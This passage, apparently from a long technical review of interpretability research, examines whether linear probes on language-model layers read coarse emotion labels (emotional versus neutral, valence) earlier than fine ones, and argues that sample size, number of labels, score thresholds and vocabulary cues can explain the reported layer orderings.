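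The result shows that a fine label can be readable before the later layers. A linear classifier using all the tokens identifies the six emotions with 87% accuracy after one layer of the 8B model, while no layer gets above 69% with the last token alone. Using all the tokens improves the emotion scores by 10 to 18 points across the three models, but the review scores by at most 4. This is probably because the emotion in these texts often depends on one or two words, such as "lonely" or "thrilled", which the last token's vector doesn't fully preserve. The combination that works best includes the largest and smallest value of each activation across the tokens, which is a good way to detect a single striking word.

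The 8B model gets only 45% of the texts right when asked directly for the emotion, and 56% when told to reason step by step. It was given no labelled examples in these two tests, while the classifier had 6,000 from which it could learn how this collection uses its labels. The classifier's high accuracy after one layer is therefore weak evidence of what the model itself does with the text.

The labels are also not coarse and fine versions of the same distinction. Every film review expresses an opinion, so "positive or negative" corresponds to valence, not to Keeman's distinction between emotional and neutral. The emotion texts come from another source, so their labels may just be easier to guess from single words. Grouping the six emotions into pleasant and unpleasant and probing both labels on the same texts would remove the difference in source. Surprise would have to be left out, since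 it can be either.

### Where valence appears

Valence is a natural candidate for an intermediate step between "emotional" and a specific emotion. If models worked from coarse to fine, they might separate pleasant from unpleasant before anger from fear. Most studies of the layers where valence appears measure something other than decodability, so they may disagree less sharply than they seem to.

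Their method comes largely from Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study by the AI company Anthropic of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters who feel one of 171 emotions, averaged the activations over the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all emotions. The resulting 171 vectors differ from one another in many directions. The direction in which they differ most is called the first principal component:

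$$w_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert w\rVert = 1}\ \mathrm{Var}_e\left(w \cdot v_e\right)$$

Here $v_e$ is the vector for emotion $e$, and the variance is taken over the emotions. At a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, an emotion's position along $w_1$ correlates with human valence ratings at $r = 0.81$ across the 45 emotions that had ratings.

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated the analysis at nearly every layer of two open models. They used stories that convey the emotion without naming it, nine per emotion. On one and the same set of stories, the two models have almost opposite profiles. In Gemma-4-E4B, which has 42 layers, the correlation with valence is 0.40 at layer 1 and 0.83 at layer 16, then drops to 0.14 at layer 17 and never recovers. In Apertus-8B, which has 32 layers, it stays near 0.09 from layer 2 to layer 16, then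 climbs from 0.20 at layer 20 to 0.72 at layer 22. van der Ben and colleagues describe valence as strongly encoded in Gemma's early layers and absent from those of Apertus.

Valence can be present in a layer even when its correlation with the first principal component is low. That component's direction, $w_1$, is calculated without valence ratings and is simply the direction in which the emotion vectors differ most, while a probe is trained to find any direction that predicts the label. Suppose the vectors have a variance of 3 along valence and a variance of 4 along an unrelated direction at right angles to it. The first principal component is then the unrelated direction, and its correlation with valence is 0. If the unrelated variance falls from 4 to 2 in the next layer, the correlation jumps to 1, even though the valence component hasn't changed and a probe could read it equally well in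 either layer.

This would explain how a correlation can collapse from one layer to the next in Gemma-4-E4B. The overall arrangement of the model's 171 vectors changes little across layers. Every pair of layers scores at least 0.73 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the information about valence is still present after the collapse.

The same reasoning casts doubt on the apparent absence of valence from the early layers of Apertus. The correlation there is 0.37 at layer 1, falls to 0.09 at layer 2, and then stays the same to three decimals up to layer 8. One would expect such a flat line if layer 2 added a large component unrelated to valence that dominated the variance from then on. Valence could still be in the residual stream but account for less of the variance. A probe for pleasant versus unpleasant emotions on the same activations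 would show whether it is there.

Choi and Weber trained a separate linear probe for each pair of emotions at each layer, using Reddit comments that human raters had labelled with an emotion and the model had classified correctly. They treated each probe's accuracy as the distance between its two emotions, used these distances to draw a two-dimensional map, and tested whether each layer's map matched human ratings better than maps with shuffled labels. It did in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and in 17 of 32 layers of Mistral-7B, including the last 14.

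These counts cover valence and arousal (how calm or excited an emotion is) together, so they don't show at which layers valence alone is present. They also depend on how the map is drawn. With another common method, the number of matching layers rises to 41 in Gemma and falls to 10 in Mistral. Emotions can also be decodable in layers where the map doesn't match human ratings. In Gemma-2-9B, Choi and Weber's average accuracy for pairs of emotions is above 0.9 in every layer, including the six without a match.

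In Mistral-7B, average accuracy ranges from about 0.55 in the weakest layers, which are the early ones, to 0.89 in the strongest (chance is 0.5). Mistral may make emotions readable much later than Gemma does, but the low early accuracy may also be partly due to the probes. Choi and Weber averaged over all tokens. Bollepally and colleagues did the same with the input vectors of a Llama model and read ten emotions with 54.5% accuracy, so it would be odd if Mistral's word vectors contained almost no information about emotion. Choi and Weber's probes penalize large weights, which a probe needs when the activations are small, as they can be in early layers. Unless the activations are rescaled first, the penalty can make a readable label look unreadable. Running the same probes on rescaled activations would be an easy check.

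### Words first, context later

Sofroniew and colleagues also report that early layers represent the emotional tone of individual words, while later layers represent the emotion that fits the context. This differs from the distinction between coarse and fine labels.

They tested this with pairs of nearly identical prompts. In one pair, a user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 milligrams of a painkiller or 8,000, a dangerous dose. The early layers show no clear difference between the prompts along the vector for "terrified", but a large one develops in the later layers. In another pair, a user says that their marriage has been "really good" or "really hard" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. The early layers differ mainly at the word "good" or "hard", while the late layers continue to differ through the description of the party.

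Negation shows a similar pattern across layers. At the emotion word, "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion look much alike in the early layers. In the late layers, the activation along that emotion's vector falls to nearly zero for the negated version. A probe on the early layers could therefore classify "not feeling joy" as joy.

The vectors in these experiments stand for specific emotions. When a sentence says that one person has one emotion and another person has a different one, the matching vectors are already active at the two emotion words in the early layers. So when a text names the emotion, the fine label can be available from the start, with no sign that the model needed a coarser one first. The later layers add whose emotion it is and whether it applies. The experiments measure how strongly activations point along a given vector, not accuracy, and they refer only to "early" and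 "late" layers, so the results can't be compared precisely with Keeman's depths.

The clearest case of a fine label becoming readable before a coarse one comes from outside emotion research. A probe can recover a token's exact identity in the earliest layers, even though current vocabularies often contain more than 100,000 tokens. A word's grammatical class has only a dozen or so labels, but it can take longer to become readable. In "She watched the light fade", the vector for "light" identifies the word at the input, but the word could be a noun, an adjective or a verb until attention has brought in information from the neighbouring words.

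So the order seems to depend on how much context a label requires; the number of labels doesn't determine it. On this reading, Keeman's two-way label may be readable early because single words reveal it, while distinguishing grief from terror requires more of the story. Pairs like the painkiller prompts could test this. If only a digit separates an emotional text from a neutral one, a two-way probe that depends on single words should reach its highest accuracy much later than layer 4.

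### Coarse and fine labels on the same texts

The most direct test would be to train a coarse probe and a fine probe on the same texts in the same model, then use the same rule to find the layer where each label becomes readable. None of the studies described here reports this comparison for emotion, but two come close, and their existing data might be enough to make it.

Bollepally and colleagues trained a probe for each of the 45 pairs of their ten emotions. Every probe has two labels, so differences in accuracy come from the emotions themselves.

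| Pair | Probe on activations | Word counts |
|---|---|---|
| Afraid vs terrified | 60.3% | 61.4% |
| Angry vs furious | 60.9% | 57.2% |
| Devastated vs sad | 75.5% | 66.7% |
| Sad vs hopeful | 97.5% | 88.1% |
| Furious vs grateful | 98.0% | 87.5% |
| Lonely vs furious | 98.8% | 92.7% |

The range from 60 to 99% shows how much two-way tasks can vary in difficulty. Human readers may also find "afraid" and "terrified" nearly impossible to tell apart, since the texts are short and many frightening situations would suit either word. The last row is more surprising because the probe separates loneliness from fury, which are both unpleasant, at least as well as it separates fury from gratitude. If the model first sorted emotions by valence and then divided each group, one would expect the pair with opposite valence to be easier to separate. But these figures don't show how the separation develops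 from layer to layer.

Choi and Weber trained their pairwise probes at every layer. Their 20 emotion labels for Gemma-2-9B include neutral, which gives 19 pairs of neutral with an emotion and 171 pairs of two emotions. The paper reports only the average over all pairs. Plotting each group's average accuracy by layer would compare "emotional or not" with "which emotion" on the same collection of texts, with two labels in every probe. In Gemma, both averages may be too close to perfect accuracy to show which distinction becomes readable first. Mistral leaves more room for a difference to show, unless its low early scores are an effect of the penalty.

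Zhang and Zhong's seven-way probes could provide another test of Keeman's order. Merging the six emotions into one category turns each prediction into a two-way answer, so the saved predictions at each depth would give a coarse score without new training. The result would be rough because there are only five depths, and it would favour the coarse label because the share of machine-written posts differs between categories. The test would be useful with more depths in the first quarter of the network and only human-written posts.

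The table lists the depths. Onset is the first measured depth at which a score has risen 90% of the way from its first measured value to its peak. It is included where the study gives enough figures to calculate it. The entries for van der Ben and colleagues are correlations with valence on the stories written by Gemma-4-E4B. The other entries are classification accuracies.

| Study and model | Labels | Number of classes | Onset (depth) | Peak (depth) |
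|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tak and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B | emotions, last token | 13 | not given | levels off at 0.63 |
| Zhang and Zhong, Llama 3.2 3B | emotions and neutral, last token | 7 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Zhang and Zhong, Qwen3-4B | emotions and neutral, last token | 7 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Bollepally and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | emotions, all tokens | 10 | not given | 0.39, similar from 0.29 to 0.61 |
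| Di Palma and colleagues, Llama 1B, 3B, 8B | positive or negative, last token | 2 | not given | 0.56, 0.50, 0.38–0.47 |
| Di Palma and colleagues, Llama 1B, 3B, 8B | emotions, last token | 6 | not given | 0.50, 0.18, 0.16 |
| Di Palma and colleagues, Llama 1B, 3B, 8B | emotions, all tokens | 6 | not given | 0.13 (tied with 0.69), 0.07, 0.03 |
| Choi and Weber, Gemma-2-9B | pairs drawn from 20 emotions, all tokens | 2 | above 0.9 accuracy in every layer | 0.48 |
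| Choi and Weber, Mistral-7B | pairs drawn from 16 emotions, all tokens | 2 | not given | 0.84 |
| van der Ben and colleagues, Gemma-4-E4B | valence ratings | continuous | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| van der Ben and colleagues, Apertus-8B | valence ratings | continuous | 0.72 | 0.97 |

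## Why a two-way task can reach its ceiling earlier than an eight-way task on the same signal

Even if a fair comparison confirmed Keeman's order, with emotional versus neutral becoming readable several layers before the eight emotions, a single mechanism could explain it. A signal that grows steadily from layer to layer produces the same order, because telling eight things apart takes a stronger signal than telling two apart. How much of the gap this explains depends on the score he used, the number of texts per label, and how far apart the labels lie in the activations.

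### One signal, two saturation layers

The arithmetic comes from perception experiments in which a person has to say which of several intervals contained a faint signal. Green and Dai (1991), in *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals*, calculate how often the best possible guess is right. A probe's task has the same form, since it computes one score per label and picks the highest. Suppose every score varies randomly around its average with a standard deviation of 1, and the average is $d$ for the correct label and 0 for the others. With $K$ labels, the probability of a correct answer is

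$$P_K = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x-d)\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}\,dx$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal bell curve, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of its area to the left of $x$. If the correct label scores $x$, each other label scores lower with probability $\Phi(x)$, and all $K-1$ of them score lower with probability $\Phi(x)^{K-1}$. The integral averages this probability over the possible values of $x$. For two labels it simplifies to $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$. For eight, Green and Dai give the approximation $\Phi((d-1.346)/1.182)$, accurate to a quarter of a percentage point.

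At $d = 2$, the two-way accuracy is 92% and the eight-way accuracy 71%. Now let $d$ grow by 0.25 per layer:

| Layer | $d$ | Two-way accuracy | Eight-way accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 76% | 39% |
| 8 | 2 | 92% | 71% |
| 12 | 3 | 98% | 92% |
| 16 | 4 | 99.8% | 98.6% |

The two-way task passes 90% at layer 8 and the eight-way task at layer 12. The signal gradually becomes strong enough for each task, without any special change at either layer.

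The example assumes that the scores vary independently, a condition stated explicitly in *d' for m-alternative Forced-choice*, a manual page for the R statistics package psyphy. It also assumes that all labels are equally distinct and that the probe has the best scoring rule without learning it from examples. The growth of 0.25 per layer is arbitrary, and a different rate would change the layer numbers but not the order.

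In an experiment with logic puzzles, most of the apparent difference in difficulty between two types of question comes from the number of possible answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, probed the final layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on puzzles about who lives in which house. One version asks whether a given person lives in a given house, and the other asks which person does. On the hardest puzzles, probe accuracy is 60% for the yes-or-no version and 37% for the other. But guessing gives 50% and 22%, so the probes cover 20% and 19% of the distance from guessing to perfect accuracy. The shares are 27% and 29% for medium puzzles, and 61% and 65% for easy ones.

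### AUROC removes most of this effect

Keeman scores his probes by AUROC, partly because earlier work had shown that the choice of metric can make a model's abilities appear to jump suddenly. AUROC also avoids most of the effect in the example, because it compares two texts on one score, while accuracy compares several scores for one text. If the grief score averages $d$ for grief texts and 0 for all others, a random grief text outranks a random other text with probability $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$. At $d = 2$ that is 0.92, whether the other texts come from one emotion or seven.

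A probe with a softmax does a little better, because its probability for grief also depends on the other scores. An ideal two-way probe then reaches an AUROC of $\Phi(d)$, or 0.98 at $d = 2$, and an ideal eight-way probe falls between 0.92 and 0.98. So a gap of 21 points in accuracy corresponds to a gap of less than 6 points in AUROC.

These formulas allow a rough check on the vignette scores. A two-way AUROC that rounds to 1.000 implies a $d$ of at least 3.29, and eight labels with that separation would have an AUROC of at least 0.990. The measured eight-way scores are all lower, from 0.933 to 0.989. Chance could explain the small shortfall in the four larger models, because the five test parts contain about 1,850 emotional-neutral pairs in all, and a probe with a true AUROC of 0.998 may well rank them all correctly. But if emotions in the two 1B models were as far apart as emotional and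 neutral texts, even the better eight-way score, 0.954, would imply at least 16 misordered pairs in the two-way task, where Keeman found none.

The number of labels alone therefore can't explain the gap in the 1B models. The gap could still come from having fewer texts per emotion, or from emotions lying closer to one another than to neutral texts.

### Few texts in many dimensions

A real probe has to learn its scoring rule from examples. With a fifth of the texts held out, about 77 emotional vignettes remain for training, but only 9 or 10 for each emotion.

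To see what this costs, take a simple probe for two classes that scores each text along the line between the two class averages. The probe has to estimate those averages, and each estimate is slightly off in every dimension. With thousands of dimensions, these small errors add up. If the true averages are a distance $\Delta$ apart, in units of the noise in each dimension, then with $D$ dimensions and $n$ training texts per class the held-out AUROC is roughly

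$$\mathrm{AUROC} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{2\,(\Delta^2 + 2D/n)}}\right)$$

For a two-way task in 2,048 dimensions with the class averages 6 apart, the AUROC is 0.996 with 77 texts per class and 0.89 with 10. To reach 0.99, the averages have to be 5.5 apart with 77 texts per class and 8.5 apart with 10. If the distance grows with depth, the probe with fewer examples therefore saturates at a later layer.

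The formula probably exaggerates the effect, since it assumes equal and independent noise in all dimensions. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which makes the averages easier to estimate. But the bias still clearly favours the two-way task.

With this many weights, the probe can fit almost any labelling of its training texts, so checking whether it separates them doesn't help. A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the number of ways a flat boundary can divide a set of points into two classes. For example, there are 16 ways to colour the four corners of a square using two colours, and a straight line can separate the colours in 14 of them. It fails only in the two where opposite corners match and neighbouring ones differ.

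Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the general count by adding one point at a time. If a boundary that separates the old points can pass exactly through the new one, a tiny shift puts the new point on either side, so the old labelling yields two new ones. Otherwise it yields only one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so for $m$ points in $D$ dimensions

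$$C(m+1, D) = C(m, D) + C(m, D-1), \qquad C(m, D) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{D-1}\binom{m-1}{i}$$

The count applies to boundaries through the origin. An adjustable offset adds one dimension, so the square has $D = 3$ and $C(4,3) = 2(1+3+3) = 14$.

When there are no more points than dimensions, the formula gives $2^m$, which is every possible labelling. (The points must be in general position, meaning that no $D$ or fewer of them are linearly dependent.) Keeman's two-way task has 192 texts in at least 2,048 dimensions, so a linear probe can perfectly fit any of the roughly $6 \times 10^{57}$ labellings, including one assigned by coin flips. The same is true when the task is to separate one emotion from the other seven. Even with 4,096 texts in 2,048 dimensions, a linear probe could still perfectly fit half of all labellings.

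For the check with 24 vivid neutral texts, Keeman trained the two-way probe on all 192 texts. Its average probability of "emotional" was 0.999 for the vignettes and 0.040 for the vivid texts, which he calls a 25-fold margin. But 0.999 is a training score, and a probe trained on random labels could score about as high. The 0.040 is informative because the probe had not seen the vivid texts.

Cover's count says little about held-out scores. The pattern-recognition blog 37steps, in *curse of dimensionality*, objects that it treats all labellings as equally likely, which is never true of real data. Zhang and colleagues approach training scores from the other side, with an upper limit on how well a probe can fit random two-way labels. If its weights can store $B$ bits, its expected training accuracy on $m$ texts is at most

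$$\frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{2}\cdot\frac{B}{m}}$$

Even with only one bit for each of the 2,048 weights, the limit for 192 texts is far above 100%, so it rules out nothing. Lowering the limit to 60% would take about 71,000 texts.

### The eight-way task has no neutral texts

Only the two-way task includes the 96 neutral controls, so it is not a coarser version of the eight-way task, and the score on one does not limit the score on the other. Suppose the model represented the eight emotions as separate clusters but placed neutral texts in the same cluster as vigilance. The eight-way probe would score perfectly while the two-way probe confused vigilance with neutral. The model could just as well place all emotional texts in one cluster far from the neutral ones, in which case the two-way probe would score perfectly while the eight-way probe confused the emotions with one another.

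The distances between the classes probably differ too. A grief story and a terror story both have something serious at stake, unlike the controls, so they should have more in common with each other than with a story about a man updating a spreadsheet.

Bollepally and colleagues showed with pairwise probes that distances also vary among the emotions, and an average over eight emotions hides these differences. If a probe ranked one pair at random, such as rage and loathing, and the other 27 pairs perfectly, those two emotions would each have an AUROC of $6.5/7 \approx 0.93$, and the average over all eight would be 0.982. Llama-3-8B instruct scores 0.981. Almost all of its shortfall could therefore come from a single pair of emotions, which would be poor evidence for a general difficulty with categorization.

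### The threshold moves the layers

Lee and colleagues define a feature as linearly represented at a layer if some linear map predicts its labels with an expected loss of at most $\varepsilon$. Whether a feature meets this definition depends on the set of labels, the loss and the tolerance $\varepsilon$, so the saturation layer also depends on all three.

The example with one steadily growing signal shows by how much:

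| Rule for calling a label readable | Two-way task | Eight-way task |
|---|---|---|
| 75% accuracy | layer 4 | layer 9 |
| 90% accuracy | layer 8 | layer 12 |
| 99% accuracy | layer 14 | layer 17 |
| 90% of the way from chance to perfect | layer 10 | layer 12 |
| 0.5 bits of information about the label | layer 7 | layer 5 |

The gap shrinks from five layers to two as the rule changes, and in the last row the order reverses. Bits measure how much the probe's answer reduces uncertainty about the label, which starts at 1 bit for two equally likely labels and 3 bits for eight. At layer 8, the eight-way answers provide more information even though they are right less often: 1.32 bits at 71% accuracy, if the errors fall evenly on the wrong labels, compared with 0.60 bits at 92% for the two-way answers.

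A threshold set at a fixed number of bits is no fairer than one set at a fixed accuracy, because it favours the task with more bits to recover. If the order in which two labels become readable depends on the threshold rule, that order alone can't be evidence for two mechanisms. A convincing result would hold under several rules chosen before looking at the curves.

### Fairer comparisons

The easiest fix is to equalize the sample sizes by drawing 12 emotional and 12 neutral texts at random, retraining the two-way probe, and repeating this a few hundred times. If the probe still saturates at layer 4, the larger number of examples didn't cause its early ceiling. If it now saturates at layer 8, much of the gap came from the study's unequal sample sizes.

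Pairwise probes would equalize the number of labels as well. Each of the eight emotions has 12 vignettes and 12 matched controls, which allows eight comparisons of an emotion with its controls and 28 comparisons between two emotions, all with 12 texts on each side. If grief separates from its controls at an earlier layer than it separates from terror, neither sample size nor the number of labels can explain the difference. With so few texts, a single AUROC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.07, so only averages over many pairs would be reliable. Using the 192 vignettes from the follow-up study would reduce this error.

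Neither design tests a hierarchy, because neither gives the same texts both a coarse and a fine label. A researcher can add the coarse label by dividing the eight emotions into two groups, such as pleasant and unpleasant, and leaving out the neutral texts. The researcher must decide in advance which group amazement and vigilance belong to.

If the coarse answer comes from merging the eight-way predictions, coarse accuracy can never be lower than fine accuracy, because every correct fine answer is also a correct coarse one. With a single signal at $d = 2$, 71% of the fine answers are right. Three sevenths of the errors land in the correct group by chance, which raises coarse accuracy to 83%. Coarse accuracy passes 90% at layer 10, two layers before fine accuracy does, even though the example contains no hierarchy.

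Comparing different groupings avoids this. There are 35 ways to divide eight emotions into two groups of four, and the two-way probes for all of them would use the same texts, sample sizes and number of labels. If all emotions are equally distinct, all 35 groupings should become readable at about the same layer. If the model represents valence first, the pleasant-unpleasant grouping should become readable well before the others. It would come first by chance only one time in 35.

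Scores in bits are also more useful when the labels are nested, because the 3 bits of an eight-way label split into 1 bit for the group and 2 bits for the emotion within it, and each part can be tracked separately from layer to layer. A single signal at $d = 2$ recovers 35% of the group bit and 48% of the other two, so the coarse part is not recovered sooner. If a real model had nearly all of the group bit while the other two were still close to zero, the number of labels could not explain the difference.

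Description-length probing takes the number of training examples into account as well. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, ask how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version of the method, the sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels without any help, at $\log_2 K$ bits each. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

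$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i}\log_2 p_i\left(\text{labels in block } i+1 \mid \text{activations}\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability from the probe trained on the first $i$ blocks. The fewer examples the probe needs to learn a label, the shorter the code, even if the final accuracy is the same. Without a probe, 96 eight-way labels take 288 bits and 192 two-way labels take 192 bits, so one would compare the share of these bits that each probe saves. The code length can also keep falling after accuracy has reached its ceiling, as the probe becomes more confident or learns faster. With only 96 vignettes, the first blocks would be tiny and the result would depend on the order of the texts, so one would need to average over many orders.

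### If emotional and neutral texts really are further apart

Keeman could accept all of this and still have a finding. If emotional and neutral stories are further apart in the early layers than grief and terror stories are, that is a fact about the model's activations, and the example of word identity and grammatical class shows that it could have been otherwise. A wide separation could also affect the model's later processing, since later layers have to extract the information from the same noisy vectors as the probe.

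This reply holds for decodability, and the results for the 1B models give it some support. But the separation also depends on the texts. Controls with something at stake but no clear emotion would probably lie closer to the vignettes, and a set of eight emotions with no pair as similar as rage and loathing would lie further apart. A single process can also separate some texts more widely than others, so a difference in separation doesn't by itself show that there are two stages.

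How the distances grow from layer to layer would be more informative than how large they are. If one process strengthens the whole signal, the distance between emotional and neutral texts and the distances between emotions, all measured relative to the spread within each group, should grow roughly in proportion. If detection is a separate early step, the emotional-neutral distance should level off while the distances between emotions are still small, and the distances between emotions should then grow in later layers.

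With accuracies in place of AUROCs, one could estimate $d$ at each layer from either task. A formula by Smith (1982), in *Simple algorithms for M-alternative forced-choice calculations*, needs only a logarithm:

$$d \approx \left(0.86 - 0.085\,\ln(K-1)\right)\,\ln\frac{(K-1)P}{1-P}$$

where $P$ is the accuracy. For 92% on two labels and 71% on eight, it gives 2.1 and 2.0, close to the true value of 2 in both cases. The conversion breaks down near the ceiling. Smith notes that in a four-way task, raising $d$ from 0 to 0.5 adds 14 points of accuracy, while raising it from 3.0 to 3.5 adds fewer than 3. At a perfect score, the formula gives no finite value. Since the two-way probe is at its ceiling from layer 3 to 6 onwards, its accuracy can't show whether the emotional-neutral distance levels off there or continues to grow. That would take a measure that still changes after the ceiling, such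 as the distance between the class averages, the description length, or the amount of added noise the probe can tolerate.

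## Control experiments: vocabulary, writing style and untrained networks

A wide early separation between emotional and neutral stories supports Keeman's claim only if it is due to emotion. The stories may also differ in vocabulary or style, and such differences can be readable even in an untrained network. Keeman ran controls for some of these explanations, and other recent studies suggest what the missing controls might show.

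### Words other than emotion words

To check that his stories don't name emotions, Keeman matched them against lists of 20 to 25 words for each of six emotions and about 35 words each for positive and negative tone. The great majority of the stories contained none of the listed emotion words. He concludes that the word cues a sentiment classifier could use can't explain the probe scores.

But those lists contain only about 200 words, chosen in advance, and they test only whether the stories name an emotion. Keeman doesn't report results from a trained word-count classifier, which would test whether any difference in vocabulary separates the two groups. Such a classifier counts every word in the labelled stories and learns a weight for each, so it might associate "urn" and "withdrawal" with emotional stories and "spreadsheet" with neutral ones.

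Such classifiers can do very well. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), one trained on about 5,000 texts detects toxic language with an AUROC of 0.90. On sentiment it reaches 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a method that uses model activations. *Structured but Silent* (2026) sorts user requests by the capabilities they call for. A classifier based on word counts gets 83% of ordinary requests right, and a probe on Llama 3.1 8B gets 94%. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the scores fall to 39% and 60%. The probe clearly has access to more than word counts, but its lower score on the misleading requests suggests that it also relies partly on wording.

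A low score from a word-count classifier on Keeman's stories would be hard to interpret, because these classifiers need many examples. With 500 training texts instead of 5,000, the toxicity classifier in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* drops from 0.90 to 0.84, and Keeman has only about 154 per fold. A probe on the averaged input vectors would be the fairer baseline here. Related words have similar vectors, so the probe can connect "urn" in a training story with "coffin" in a held-out one, which a word count can't do. Each story should also stay in the same fold as its control. Otherwise the classifier learns from a training story that "college fund" means "emotional" and mislabels the held-out control, which artificially lowers the baseline.

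Vocabulary may still affect what is read from later layers. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* finds that in some middle layers, a word's identity becomes harder to decode while the influence of wording may persist. The paper argues against assuming that representations progress smoothly from words to meaning as depth increases.

### Vivid writing

Keeman's emotional stories are richer in detail than their controls, which he describes as comparatively flat and procedural. He wrote his 24 vivid neutral texts to match the stories in sensory detail and roughly in length (an average of 105 words, compared with 116 for the stories). They describe technical processes, natural scenes, commercial scenes and routine procedures, with six texts of each kind. The two-way probe gave them a mean probability of 0.04 of being emotional and misclassified none. The highest probability,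 0.34, was for a description of a salt flat.

These figures come from layer 10 of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B instruct, but the two-way probe in that model already saturates at layer 4. At layer 0, the mean probability was 0.32 and some texts scored above 0.5. By layer 7, the mean was below 0.17. An average of 0.17 could mean that the probe is slightly unsure about every text or confidently misclassifies four of the 24. Keeman gives no figure for layer 4, so the control shows that the probe distinguishes vividness from emotion at layer 10, but not at layer 4, which the claim about early detection depends on.

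Keeman attributes the vivid texts' higher scores at layer 0 to vocabulary they share with the emotional stories, and the decline to processing that resolves what word statistics can't. If he is right, the probe at layer 4 may still rely partly on words, even though it already ranks every emotional story above every neutral one. Smaller activations in early layers may also explain some of the decline, because they can make a penalized probe's probabilities less extreme. Calculating an AUROC for emotional stories against vivid texts at each layer would avoid this problem.

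The scores also differ by subject. The mean is 0.003 for routine procedures, 0.012 for technical processes, 0.030 for commercial scenes and 0.113 for nature. The two lowest groups describe procedures, like the neutral controls in the training data, so a probe that had learned to tell procedures from events could produce the same ranking. The texts also can't show whether the probe detects high stakes instead of emotion, because Keeman deliberately kept human stakes, urgency and danger out of them. A harder test would be a dry account of a company takeover with a lot of money at stake and nobody visibly upset.

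In another control, Keeman removed the two solved examples from the prompt. In the same model, the two-way AUROC stayed at 1.000 and the eight-way score rose from 0.934 to 0.938. The labels "joy" and "sadness" in the examples therefore don't supply the signal, at least in this model.

### What the last token can contain

Probes on the last token start near chance because attention has not yet brought in information from the earlier words. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained last-token probes to detect ambition, investigation, democracy and envy in short texts, with about 8,000 to 15,000 examples per concept. In Llama-3-8B, accuracy is close to 50% at the input and well above it in every later layer. This jump shows where attention begins to bring in information, so it should not be taken as the point where the model recognizes ambition.

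The jump can be just as abrupt for labels with more than two values. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) trained probes on single tokens to distinguish four kinds of sentence construction in BERT, an older 12-layer transformer. The probes' accuracy is near 25% (chance) at layer 1 and above 90% from layer 2 on.

Studies number the layers differently, which matters when the effect happens this early. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) starts at 0 and reads the last token after each layer has run, so its layer 0 already includes a round of attention. In other studies, layer 0 is the input, before any attention.

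As noted earlier, Keeman's varying scores at layer 0 can't come from the colon's input vector. He describes the layer-0 probe as effectively a word-count classifier. That description would fit a probe on the first layer's output, since one round of attention gives the colon something like a weighted average of the words' vectors.

But his numbering suggests that layer 0 is the input. His highest layer number in the 32-layer Llama is 32, so with layer 0 he has 33 readings, one for the input and one for each layer. If so, the probe must have read something other than the colon, perhaps an average over all tokens, and saturation at layer 4 would no longer show how soon attention brings the information to the colon. Checking which vectors his released code saves would settle this.

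### Moral language during training

The clearest example of vocabulary setting the order in which labels become readable comes from a study of moral language, Orion Reblitz-Richardson's *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (June 2026). He probed OLMo-2 1B, a 16-layer model, at 37 points in its training, from step 0 to step 36,000, using copies of the weights that its developers had published.

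His main test has 240 pairs of sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Average accuracy across the layers is 59% at step 0, 94% at step 4,000 and about 95% from then on. After step 4,000 it is uniformly high in all 16 layers, so probe accuracy can no longer show any order among them. Reblitz-Richardson compared this with three other two-way tasks, using the same method:

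| Task | What differs within a pair | Word counts | First step with 70% accuracy | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral or neutral | "betrayed" / "greeted" | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| Sentiment | "excellent" / "terrible" | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral valence in context | lying to "protect" / to "humiliate" a brother | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Syntax | correct / scrambled word order and similar errors | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

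Every task has two labels, so the number of labels can't explain the order. The order matches the word-count scores exactly, with labels that are easier to predict from vocabulary becoming readable earlier. The order of the last two is uncertain, because individual runs for moral valence in context reach 70% anywhere between steps 4,000 and 7,000. The same may hold across layers, where single words could make Keeman's two-way label readable before the eight emotions. Word-count scores for both of his tasks would show whether this explanation is possible.

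Reblitz-Richardson calls the pairs in the third row compositional, because a reader has to combine several words to judge them. For example, one sentence is "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother", and its pair replaces "protect" with "humiliate", which changes the motive but not the action. The 200 pairs use four constructions, which vary the motive, the target, the consequence or the role of the people involved. A classifier that uses only how often each word appears still beats chance on these pairs, because the swapped word is itself a clue.

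He therefore trained probes on three constructions and tested them on the fourth, which shares almost none of their swapped words. By the end of training, the probes reach 85% on the unseen construction, about the same as on familiar ones, while accuracy from word counts drops to 60%. On the construction that varies people's roles, where word counts do worst, probes trained on the other three still reach 81%. Transfer accuracy is close to chance at step 0 and rises mostly between steps 2,000 and 9,000. Accuracy within the familiar constructions is highest in layers 8 to 10, the middle of the network.

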